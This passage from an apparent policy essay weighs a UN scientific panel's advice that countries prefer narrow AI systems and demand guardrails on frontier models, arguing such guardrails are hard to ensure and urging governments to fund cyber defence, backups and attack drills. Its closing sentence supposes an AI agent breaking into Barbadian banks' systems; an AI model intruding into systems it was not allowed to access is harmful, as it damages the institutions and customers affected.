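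The panel attached a condition that answers part of this objection, writing that countries should pursue narrower systems while ensuring effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment. Most countries cannot ensure this, because the models belong to companies under other governments' laws. It is also unclear whether the guardrails would be good enough. Bengio said in July that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

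The panel's advice is therefore a sound guide to what a ministry should buy, but it overstates how much danger a country can avoid by buying carefully. A government that reduces its testing work by choosing narrow tools should put some of the saved effort into defending its networks, keeping backups and practising for attacks. Even if Barbados used AI only for hurricane forecasts, its banks would still need help responding if an AI agent broke into their systems.
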